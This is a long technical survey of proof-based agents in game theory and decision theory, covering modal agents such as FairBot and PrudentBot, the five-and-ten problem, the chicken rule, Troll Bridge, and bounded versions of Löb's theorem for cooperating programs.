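No program does as well as possible against every opponent, because for any program X, somebody can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles to this kind of optimality even among modal agents, which, unlike CliqueBot, are not sensitive to how an opponent's code is spelled.

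Whenever two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, because they defect against DefectBot. Any workable notion of a best agent would have to discount opponents like TrollBot, and nobody has found a natural rule for doing so.

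Another obstacle is that a modal agent can be safe against all modal agents and still be exploited by a program that is not one. JustBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. JustBot makes the same moves as FairBot against every opponent, and their formulas don't show the difference between them, but a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text will exploit JustBot.

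Modal agents can also miss opportunities for mutual cooperation. Consider a program that cooperates if PA is consistent and PA proves that its opponent cooperates. PA is consistent but can't prove that it is, so FairBot never finds the proof it needs and both programs defect. A FairBot that searches in PA+1 does cooperate with this program. But Barasz and colleagues describe a series of such programs, called WaitFairBot, each requiring a stronger consistency assumption than the last. For every modal agent that defects against DefectBot, there is a point in the series after which it achieves mutual cooperation with none of the programs.

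They suggest that PrudentBot may still be good enough in practice, because TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. This seems reasonable for those two, but it depends on a guess about which opponents exist, and they did not formalise this argument.

### Designed behaviour and readable code

FairBot and PrudentBot contain no payoffs. Their designers chose the rules knowing which outcomes they wanted, and the programs would play the same way even if mutual cooperation became worthless. *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025) raises a similar objection to Critch's strategy, which requires someone to specify in advance what counts as cooperating. In games with several good outcomes, the counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot give the players no method for solving the coordination or bargaining problem that remains.

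A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* also objected to how Löb's theorem produces cooperation. The commenter wanted agents to see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it because of how their actions affect the opponent. FairBot cooperates because there is a proof that it will. Payor's formula comes closer because it includes the conditional □a → b, but this is only ordinary implication, which can't express what the opponent would do if the agent acted differently.

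Barasz and colleagues also denied that their theorems show intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs have perfectly reliable access to each other's code, which people and companies lack. Suppose each player can change what their program does in the game without changing anything the other program observes. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the only outcomes of equilibria in which neither player randomises are then those of the original game, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a program on sample inputs doesn't help if its author can tell the samples from the real game, because the author can submit a program that cooperates in every test and defects in the game itself.

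## Choosing an action by proving its consequences

FairBot and PrudentBot have their designers' judgement about good outcomes built in. An agent that chooses for itself has to read a description of its situation, work out what each action leads to, and take the action with the best outcome. Dai's updateless theory describes such an agent but leaves its central part, the mathematical intuition subroutine, undefined. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev replaced that part with a search for proofs, drawing also on related ideas from Vladimir Nesov.

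The model consists of two deterministic programs. The program `world()` describes the whole situation and returns a number, the utility that the agent wants to be as high as possible. The program `agent()` returns an action. `world()` calls `agent()` somewhere inside it, and `agent()` has the source code of both. This is Newcomb's problem, where action 1 is taking the opaque box alone and action 2 is taking both boxes:

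```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to `agent()` is the prediction and the second is the choice. The agent searches every proof up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u". It then returns the a from the theorem with the largest u.

Two such theorems have short proofs that don't use the code of `agent()`. If `agent() = 1`, the opaque box contains 1,000,000 and `world()` returns 1,000,000. If `agent() = 2`, the opaque box is empty and `world()` returns 1,000. The agent therefore returns 1 and gets the million. It avoids the regress of mutual simulation because it only checks a finite list of proofs and never runs `world()`, which would run `agent()` again.

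### Why the best theorem comes true

Since the agent returns 1, the premise "agent() = 2" is false, so PA can also prove that if the agent takes both boxes, it gets a billion. One such proof would write out the agent's whole run to show that agent() = 1, then derive the conditional by the principle of explosion. But the run includes the entire search, so this proof is longer than any proof the agent examines.

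A shorter refutation might exist, but Slepnev argues that the agent won't find one. Suppose the agent could refute "agent() = 2" with a proof well under the length limit. It could then prove that action 2 leads to any utility, including one higher than a million, so it would take action 2. PA would have proved that the agent does not take the action it takes, so PA would be inconsistent. The theorem the agent acts on is different because the agent makes its premise true by acting on it.

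One reader asked why the agent could not follow this argument itself, conclude that it will take one box, and so run into a contradiction. The agent cannot, because the argument assumes that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

Another reader showed why the agent needs proofs rather than just true statements. In the reader's example, action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. Instead of searching for proofs, the agent relies on a subroutine that assigns near certainty to the conditionals "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are then true, the first only because the agent never takes action 1. Checking the subroutine's statements against the facts would reveal no error, even though relying on them left the agent with 995 less than it could have had.

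### Finding copies without being told where they are

In the twin dilemma, the world contains a second program:

```
def world():
    return payoff(agent(), twin())
```

If `twin()` has the same text as `agent()`, PA immediately proves that they return the same move. The agent can then prove that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates. If someone has rewritten the twin's code, the agent needs a longer proof that the two programs agree, but the method is otherwise the same and still doesn't require anyone to mark the twin as a copy.

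A commenter on Slepnev's post extended this to a Newcomb program that calls `agent1()` for the prediction and `agent2()` for the choice, while the agent knows its own code as `agent3()`. If the agent can prove that all three return the same action, it decides just as before. The world program never mentions `agent3()`, so the agent infers all of the dependence on its choice through that proof.

Proof search removes one of the obstacles that Soares and Fallenstein found in the graph method, which needs someone to identify every copy of the agent's algorithm and give it a node. Proving the outcome also identifies the copies. When a reader pointed out that one could replace each call to `agent()` with a constant and see which constant does best, Slepnev agreed that proof search added little in practice except the ability to recognise disguised copies. His main purpose was to show that an agent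 with perfect knowledge of its own code can still compare actions it will not take.

### The five-and-ten problem

One weakness of this agent is that its length limit must be large enough to allow the honest proofs, but the world program doesn't specify how large that is. The agent could instead search without a limit and stop as soon as each action has a proved payoff, but this can fail even when the choice is between $5 and $10.

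Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out the failure line by line. Suppose that for each action the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs, asking whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff, and keeps the first one for which the answer is yes. It starts with 5 on the list for taking $5, and with 0 on the list for taking $10. Let F be the statement that the agent takes the $5. PA can reason as follows:

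1. Taking the $5 yields 5, by the code of the world, so the agent keeps 5 for that action.
2. Suppose PA proves F. Then PA also proves that the agent does not take the $10.
3. By explosion, PA proves that taking the $10 yields 0.
4. The agent tests 0 first for taking the $10, so it keeps 0 for that action.
5. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5, so F is true.

Lines 2 to 5 show that □F implies F. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F, and since PA is sound, the agent takes the $5. The conditional "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0" is a spurious counterfactual. It is true only because the agent leaves the $10, which the agent does because it believes the conditional.

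The argument depends on line 4, which infers from the existence of a proof that the agent acts on that proof. This step is valid in PA only if PA can prove enough about the order of the search. If the step were valid without those facts, the same argument would also derive "the agent takes the $10", and PA would be inconsistent.

Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly which orders fail, for agents that use an oracle to learn whether PA proves a statement. For each action, such an agent keeps either the true payoff or the first payoff on its list. If it kept any other false payoff, PA would have refuted the action, and would then have proved the first payoff on the list too. With two actions, the agent makes the wrong choice exactly when the first payoff it tests for the better action is lower than both the true payoff of the worse action and the first payoff it tests for the worse action. If the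 possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent takes the $10 when the payoffs it has kept are equal, the results are:

| First payoff tested for the $5 | First payoff tested for the $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| any | 5 or 10 | $10 |

Some agents succeed only by luck. For example, an agent that tests 0 first for both actions gets this problem right because of how it breaks ties, and would choose wrongly if we swapped the two payoffs. Benson-Tilsen proved that the only search orders that guarantee the best choice, whatever the payoffs are, are those that start with the highest possible payoff for every action.

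Spurious proofs can also come from outside the agent. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev, who credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that accepts a proof from a separate program. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. Let X be the statement that if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it takes any other action it gets at most 5. The separate program searches for a proof of X and gives the agent any proof it finds. If X is provable, the agent therefore takes action 1, which makes X true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves X, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

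Such a proof searcher can arise without malicious design. Suppose the world performs a long calculation before paying the 10. The ordinary proof that other actions pay 10 has to include that calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice, but still because of the spurious proof.

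### The chicken rule

Slepnev and Nesov found a repair in 2011, which Slepnev published in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. They gave the agent an oracle that determines whether a formal system S, such as PA, proves a given statement, so it needs no length limit. With A for the agent and U for the world, the agent follows three steps:

1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that S proves A() = a → U() = u. Give up if some action has none.
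3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

The first step is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". If S proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action. If S is sound, the agent never has to do this. Nesov had worked out the rule a few months earlier, phrasing it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

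Two lemmas show that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The first is that S proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1,000,000, and if it takes action 2, it gets 1,000. As before, both conditionals follow from the code of U alone.

According to the second lemma, S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose S proved that action 1 yields 42. S also proves that action 1 yields 1,000,000, so it would prove A() ≠ 1. In step 1, the agent would then take some action that S proves it does not take. S would have proved a falsehood, which a sound system can't do. Step 2 therefore finds only the correct utility for each action, and step 3 returns action 1.

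The rule breaks the five-and-ten argument at line 5. If PA proved that the agent takes the $5, it would also prove that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent would take the $10 at once. The supposition that F is provable now makes F false, so Löb's theorem no longer applies. S cannot prove the second lemma, because the lemma depends on S being sound. If S could prove it, S could also derive the agent's action, and the agent would do something else.

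The same two lemmas apply to the twin dilemma, with utilities of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Slepnev called this symmetric case trivial with an oracle. He thought the case where players have different algorithms was moderately difficult, and he had "no foothold at all" on the case where they have different payoffs.

He also explained that, in theory, the oracle gives a well-defined meaning to "the action that S proves to be best". In any deterministic world, the statement "if the agent had acted differently, Santa Claus would have appeared" is true because its premise is false. An ordinary formal system can prove this statement once it can work out the agent's action, and "the best action" then has no clear meaning. The chicken rule prevents this by keeping S just short of being able to prove what the agent will do. The agent takes the action that S proves to be best whenever there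 is one.

### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. But he takes his result about search orders as some evidence that an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs can't avoid something like the rule. Starting each list with the highest payoff has a similar effect, since any action that PA refuted would appear to have that payoff.

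An agent can also leave evidence of its choice outside its reasoning. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent facing the five-and-ten problem that pictures the number it is about to select just before deciding, and at no other time. Someone with its brain scans could show that it will select 5. If the agent's own premises included the scan and an accurate account of how its brain works, the chicken rule would make it select 10, so those premises could not all be true. The rule works only for agents whose world contains no such readable evidence of their choice.

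Nesov raised a different doubt in a comment on the 2011 post. One could get the same result by finding every instance of the agent in the world and replacing it with an equivalent program that S cannot understand, but finding every instance was much of the problem the method was meant to solve. If the agent instead makes itself incomprehensible, nobody has to replace its instances from outside, but it is then unclear how somebody else could use the construction to work out what the world would be like if the agent acted differently.

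The rule is also hard to extend to agents that act on probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical theories, this might only raise the probability of such actions from zero to an infinitesimal.

One alternative was to have the agent act at random with a tiny probability, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev replied that this works only if all the copies randomise together, because otherwise, when one copy departs from its usual action by accident, the others don't. He added that randomising together is unrealistic in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

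### Searching for the best outcome first

A different search order makes the chicken rule unnecessary. The agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each action in turn to see whether PA proves that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action for which PA proves this, or the first action on its list if there is none.

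The possible outcomes in the twin dilemma are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent first looks for a proof that cooperating yields 3 and finds none, because no player who cooperates gets 3. It also finds no proof that defecting yields 3, because its twin would defect too. It then looks for a proof that cooperating yields 2, finds one, and cooperates.

This description skips a step, since PA could prove that defecting yields 3 if it could prove that the agent does not defect. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action a, then by explosion it also proves that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent therefore stops during its first round, either at a or at an earlier action that provably leads to the best outcome. It can't stop at a, because PA proved it wouldn't take that action. If it stops at the earlier action, it gets the best outcome and the spurious proof does no harm. In every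 other case there are no spurious proofs to find. The chicken rule's threat is still present, but it is implicit in the search order.

By late 2014 Slepnev had translated his agent into provability logic in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. Fallenstein welcomed this in a comment because it puts updateless agents and modal agents such as FairBot into one framework. The agent's formula mentions its actions and their outcomes only inside a □, since the agent has to reason about the world instead of running it. The world's formula can mention the agent's action directly, because the world runs the agent. As with FairBot and PrudentBot, we can find the result by going up a chain of worlds, without an actual oracle.

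For the twin dilemma, let c be the statement that the agent cooperates. Its twin provably makes the same move, so "cooperating yields 3" amounts to ¬c, and "defecting yields 3" amounts to c. The claim that cooperating yields 2 is always provable. An agent that checks cooperation before defection at each outcome therefore follows the rule

c ↔ □¬c ∨ ¬□c

The agent cooperates if the first check succeeds, defects if only the second succeeds, and cooperates if both fail. As before, □P is true in a world if P is true in every lower-numbered world.

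| World | Check 1: □¬c | Check 2: □c | The agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C |
| 1 | false | true | D |
| 2 and above | false | false | C |

In world 0 both checks succeed, and the agent acts on the first by cooperating. Only world 0 lies below world 1, so in world 1 only the second check succeeds and the agent defects. Every higher world has both cooperation and defection below it, so both checks fail and the agent cooperates because doing so yields 2. Its action is therefore the same in every world from world 2 upward, so the real agent cooperates.

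The search order protects an agent only when it reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same procedure to a program that always returns Low, in a world where High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1. If the procedure considers Med before High, it identifies Med as the program's best action. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is worth 3. The program is not running the search, so nothing prevents PA from proving that it does not take the other actions. Slepnev warned in 2010 that his agent would fail badly if it reasoned about another agent in this way.

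Soares and Fallenstein take this as a reason to doubt that ordinary implication is the right way to express what would follow from an action. The method also gives no guidance when PA can't prove what an action leads to, which can easily happen if other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do.

### Can proof length identify the genuine conditionals?

All these agents avoid spurious counterfactuals without defining them. When Slepnev published the 2011 repair, a reader suggested in the comments defining a conditional as silly if its shortest proof refutes the premise or proves the conclusion outright. Slepnev answered that one could tweak the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so any guarantee would depend on details of how the system orders its proofs.

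Scott Garrabrant later turned the idea into an informal conjecture at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. The spurious proofs described so far are unlikely to yield a counterexample because they all work by refuting φ, and once PA has refuted φ, it can prove φ → ψ and φ → ¬ψ with proofs of about the same length. A counterexample needs a misleading conditional that PA can prove without refuting its premise.

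Sam Eisenstat found one, which he sets out in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. It involves a world U and an agent A that has two actions:

- U pays 5 for action 2. For action 1, it pays 10 provided that PA is consistent, and nothing otherwise.
- A takes action 1 if PA has a proof of A() = 1 → U() = 10, and takes action 2 if there is no such proof.

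PA is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would yield 10. But PA proves that it would yield 0. To see why, reason inside PA and suppose that A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0:

1. PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would have yielded 0.
2. The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded, and PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10.
3. PA can check that the search succeeds, so PA also proves A() = 1.
4. PA therefore proves that A() = 1 and U() = 10. Since it is consistent, it does not refute the supposition that A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0.
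5. So the theory that adds this supposition to PA is consistent.

The theory mentioned in line 5 proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so PA refutes the supposition. In other words, PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 0.

PA does not prove the opposite conditional, A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0, because adding to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a consistent theory in which the agent's search succeeds, the agent takes action 1, and the payoff is 0. Since PA proves only one of the two conditionals, the conjecture implies that action 1 would really have yielded 0. It also implies that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1. The actual agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

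An unprovable conditional has no shortest proof to compare, so Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of length n. PA can then prove A() = 1 → U() = 10 as well, with a proof that traces the agent's computation and shows that it takes action 2. Every proof of this conditional is longer than n, because the agent would have taken action 1 if it had found one within the limit. The length of the misleading proof grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n, so the gap between the two lengths can be made as large as we like by increasing n.

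Eisenstat locates the mistake in line 2, an inference from the action back to the search that caused it. The inference is logically valid, but it is not allowed in surgery on a causal graph, where changing a node never changes its causes. Nobody had a satisfactory equivalent of this surgery for proofs.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the conjecture by adding facts we care about to the premises, even if this makes them contradictory. For Eisenstat's example, one assumes both that PA is consistent and that A() = 1. A short proof from the code of U then gives a payoff of 10, while a proof that the payoff is 0 has to use Gödel's theorem and is longer. This gives the intuitive answer, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to the revised conjecture too. The post also mentions that proof length handles reasoning in naive set theory badly. Before Bertrand Russell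 published his paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly sensibly with the theory's axioms, even though a very short proof leads from them to a contradiction.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* illustrates the same difficulty with a story, and he credits the results mostly to Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the simplest version, crossing yields 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it is inconsistent, while not crossing yields 0. Since PA is consistent, the bridge is safe.

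Let the agent search for the best provable payoff first and, at each payoff, check crossing before staying. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". Reason inside PA, and suppose both that PA proves X and that the agent crosses:

1. PA proves that staying yields 0, so the search ends at 0 at the latest. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0.
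2. Either of these conflicts with X, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
3. By explosion, PA also proves that crossing yields 10. The agent checks for this first, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
4. By lines 2 and 3, PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

So if PA proves X, then crossing leads to −10, which is what X states. PA therefore proves that □X implies X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent compares −10 with 0 and does not cross.

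Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded. The agent reasons as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent, and the chicken rule doesn't prevent this, because X can be proved without proving that the agent stays. He doesn't object to its choice to stay, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

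The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it must have proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge explodes. A reader thought this reasoning was sane. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player who considers an unusual move has to work out what it leads to before judging whether it would be mad. The player should not reason that only a mad player would make the move, that a mad player will also make terrible moves later, and that the move is therefore bad. This seems right about what counterfactuals are for, but it does not give a rule for excluding the agent's inference.

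The mistake does affect the choice when the agent can weigh risks. In Demski's probabilistic version, the agent gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes. It crosses if its probability of crossing is zero, stays if its probability of staying is zero, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff, staying if the payoffs are equal. The first two conditions are a chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its probability of crossing is zero.

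Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway. Crossing did not have the higher expected payoff, so the agent must have crossed because its probability of crossing was zero, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing yields −10. The agent becomes certain of this result and does not cross, however unlikely it thought an inconsistency was. The sizes of the payoffs hardly matter. If an explosion yielded only −0.000001 and a safe crossing still yielded 10, the agent would refuse to cross for the same reason.

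The agent at the bridge treats crossing as a sign that its logic is inconsistent. Demski compares this to an evidential agent that refuses to smoke because smoking is a sign of the cancer-causing lesion. Both agents treat their own action as an observation, add it to what they know, and work out what else must be true.

Experience doesn't reliably correct the error. Making the agent cross at random now and then could teach it that the bridge is safe, unless the troll punishes random crossing as another dumb reason to cross. In that case, a similar proof works. Demski reports that an agent using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved, might cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing. An ordinary learning agent that does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts out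 optimistic enough.

One commenter suspected that the result depends on arbitrary details of the agent's code, such as what it does by default. Demski answered that one can adjust the troll to punish whatever default leads the agent to cross. This makes the problem more contrived, but Demski doesn't expect real agents to meet many trolls. He is concerned with whether an account of counterfactuals is correct.

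He describes the result as a catch-22, because agents without a chicken rule are misled by spurious proofs in problems as simple as choosing between $5 and $10, while agents with one are misled by the proof at the bridge. He sees two ways out. One is to find another method of rejecting spurious proofs, perhaps through a full account of logical counterfactuals, and the other is to accept that Troll Bridge is too hard. The agent at the bridge finishes its search and reaches a decision without having to simulate itself, but it is still wrong about what would have happened if it had crossed.

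## Agents with limited proof length and computing time

The original FairBot and PrudentBot act on whether a proof exists, however long it is. A real program has to stop searching eventually, and may stop before it finds a proof that exists. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), the mirror image of FairBot. Against DefectBot, a CUPOD that reads proofs of up to 10 characters cooperates and gets 0, because any proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. Similarly, a FairBot with too low a limit defects even against CooperateBot.

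A limit on proof length also affects the argument that FairBot cooperates, which relies on Löb's theorem. The usual proof of the theorem goes from "P is provable" to "it is provable that P is provable" regardless of how long either proof is. When an agent reads only proofs of up to k symbols, each such step uses up some of those symbols, and the argument fails if the final proof is longer than k symbols.

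### A bounded version of Löb's theorem

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, found a version of the theorem that keeps track of lengths. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k symbols in a formal system S, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose S proves, for all k at once, that

□ₖp(k) → p(k)

Then there is a threshold such that S proves p(k) for every k above it. More generally, the premise may allow proofs of up to f(k) symbols instead of k, as long as f grows fast enough. The theorem depends on these conditions:

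- S can express every computable function. It needs this to describe programs and to measure the lengths of its own proofs.
- S can write the number k in roughly log k symbols, as binary notation does. A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and a statement about an agent with limit k has to mention k. If S wrote numbers as rows of tally marks, that statement would already be longer than k symbols. In binary, a limit of a trillion takes 40 digits.
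- S allows abbreviations, so that a long expression adds its full length to a proof only once.
- S can check its own proofs cheaply. If P has a proof of n symbols, then S can prove that it does in at most E(n) symbols, for some computable function E. Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems.
- f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of E(C log k), whatever the constant C. This leaves room for the self-referential part of the argument. If E(n) is proportional to n, f only has to outgrow log k, so f(k) = k is more than enough.

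The published proof had a gap, which the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found in 2026 while checking a list of open problems for Levine. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July of that year. Because the proof compares lengths inside S, S must be able to prove that f(k) becomes large enough; it isn't sufficient for this to be true. Levine calls this condition "internal domination".

Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version for a specific system, PA with two added symbols for the moves C and D, and checked it in Lean. Their system doesn't need abbreviations. They proved that the work needed to check a proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length, rather than assuming that it is small. This bound is much weaker than the proportional one, but it is sufficient, and proving it took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of code.

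### Two length-limited FairBots

Let FairBot(k) be the program that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot(k) cooperates with its own copy. S can prove from the code that □ₖp(k) implies p(k), which is the premise of the theorem.

The proof follows the one for Löb's theorem, with a budget for each step. Suppose that E(n) is proportional to n, and call a proof "short" if it has at most √k symbols. The diagonal lemma provides a statement ψ(k) that S proves equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k)". S can then reason as follows:

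1. Suppose ψ(k) has a short proof.
2. A few more lines turn it into a proof of "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k)". They add roughly log k symbols.
3. S can check the short proof, so there is also a proof, of at most E(√k) symbols, that ψ(k) has a short proof.
4. Joining the two gives a proof of p(k). Its length is about √k + E(√k), plus a multiple of log k, and this is less than k once k is large enough.
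5. FairBot(k) finds a proof of that length and cooperates, so p(k) is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 show that if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k). That is what ψ(k) states, so S has proved ψ(k) for every large k, with a single general proof of fixed length.
7. Applying the general proof to a particular k adds roughly log k symbols. For large k the result has fewer than √k symbols, so ψ(k) has a short proof.
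8. By lines 6 and 7, p(k) is true.

Lines 1 to 8 are a general proof of fixed length, so a proof of p(k) for a particular k also needs only about log k more symbols. This proof therefore fits within length k when k is large. Both programs find it, or another proof that comes earlier in their search, and cooperate. With the degree 16 bound, √k would be too long to count as "short", since E(√k) could be as large as k⁸. Duclaux and colleagues apply the argument to proofs whose length is only a power of log k.

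The two programs don't need the same limit or the same code to cooperate. If a FairBot reads only proofs of up to m symbols, those proofs may be too short to state what an opponent does when the opponent's limit has more than m digits. Critch therefore let an agent's limit increase with the length of its opponent's code. He called an agent "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever a proof of its opponent's cooperation fits within k + G(length of the opponent's code), where k is the agent's basic limit and G is an increasing function. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate once both their basic limits are above some threshold.

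### How large the limit must be

Nobody has calculated the threshold for FairBot(k), though Duclaux and colleagues show that one exists in their system. Levine lists finding an explicit value as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak formal system and two specific agents, then tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

The known bounds are no guide to practice. Ignoring all constants, k doesn't permanently exceed the 16th power of log₂ k until k is about 3 × 10³², and nobody could search through all proofs of that length. The polynomial is only an upper limit on the work needed to check a proof, so cooperation might begin at a far smaller k, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

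Running the agents is a separate difficulty. The search that Critch and colleagues describe goes through all strings of printable characters in order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. With 100 characters, there are 10⁴⁰ strings of length 20. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they would stop in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBots with a good search heuristic could run to mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer, and asked how different the two programs could be before this stopped working. Duclaux and colleagues did not test the conjecture. Completing the searches would be impractical, so they proved what their programs would do instead of running them.

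### Proving that a search fails

Some results for unlimited agents depend on proving that a search finds nothing, which PA+1 can often do. A bounded search is a finite computation, so if it fails, S can always prove this by writing out the computation, but that proof may be much longer than the search's limit.

Duclaux and colleagues use a contrary program to show that no general shortcut exists. The program searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. Since S is sound, there is no such proof. The program therefore defects, but every proof that it defects has more than k symbols.

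This leaves it unclear how the bounded PrudentBot behaves. Before cooperating with FairBot(k), PrudentBot must prove that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot, which means proving that FairBot(k)'s search fails. Suppose PrudentBot runs both its tests with the same limit k. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if the necessary proofs fit within k, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot(k) and with a copy of itself, as the unlimited version does. If the proofs don't fit, both pairings end in mutual defection.

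Whether they fit is tied to an open question about proof lengths. For any particular n, S can prove that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. The shortest proof of this has at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε > 0, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings of the twelve programs in their main table and reduced the other 9 to questions of this kind. The threshold for two FairBots has been hard to calculate, but their cooperation doesn't depend on such a question, because each of them acts on a search that succeeds.

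### Programs that prove conditionals

Critch and colleagues also studied bounded agents that look for proofs of conditionals. One of them, CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), looks for a proof of "if I cooperate with my opponent, my opponent cooperates with me", and cooperates if it finds one within its limit k. Two copies cooperate when k is large, even though each makes its cooperation depend on the other's. A proof that both cooperate can be extended by a few lines to prove the conditional that each is looking for. Such a proof would therefore make both cooperate, so the bounded version of Löb's theorem applies. CIMCIC also cooperates with FairBot(k), by a similar argument, and no opponent can exploit it.

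The companion program DIMCID is meant to prevent exploitation. It searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and defects if it finds one. Critch and colleagues proved that it defects against copies of itself and against CUPOD, and left the proof that it cooperates with CooperateBot as an easy exercise.

The answer to the exercise was wrong. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against every program when k is large enough. Let d be the statement that DIMCID defects and e the statement that its opponent defects. DIMCID searches for a proof of ¬d → e, which is equivalent to "d or e", so a proof of d needs only a short extra step to become a proof of the conditional. If DIMCID could find a proof of the conditional, it would defect, and d would be true. By Löb's theorem, S proves d, whatever the opponent does.

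DIMCID defects against CooperateBot because of a spurious counterfactual. It proves that CooperateBot would defect if DIMCID cooperated, and the proof works only because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. CIMCIC also looks for a conditional that can be vacuously true, but it cooperates when it finds a proof of one. If S had a short proof that CIMCIC does not cooperate, the conditional would follow and CIMCIC would cooperate, so S would have proved something false. CIMCIC thus has a version of the chicken rule built in, while DIMCID does the opposite and defects once S proves that it will.

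The theorem that DIMCID always defects also settles its game with FairBot(k), which Critch and colleagues had left open. FairBot(k) cannot prove that DIMCID cooperates, so both defect. The game between CUPOD and CIMCIC is still undecided. CUPOD never exploits an opponent, so it cannot defect while CIMCIC cooperates. Each of the other three outcomes would follow from a different answer to the question about failed searches.

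These results don't require the agents to be deterministic. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two copies with a large proof limit meet, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If q is 0.95, both cooperate at least 90 percent of the time.

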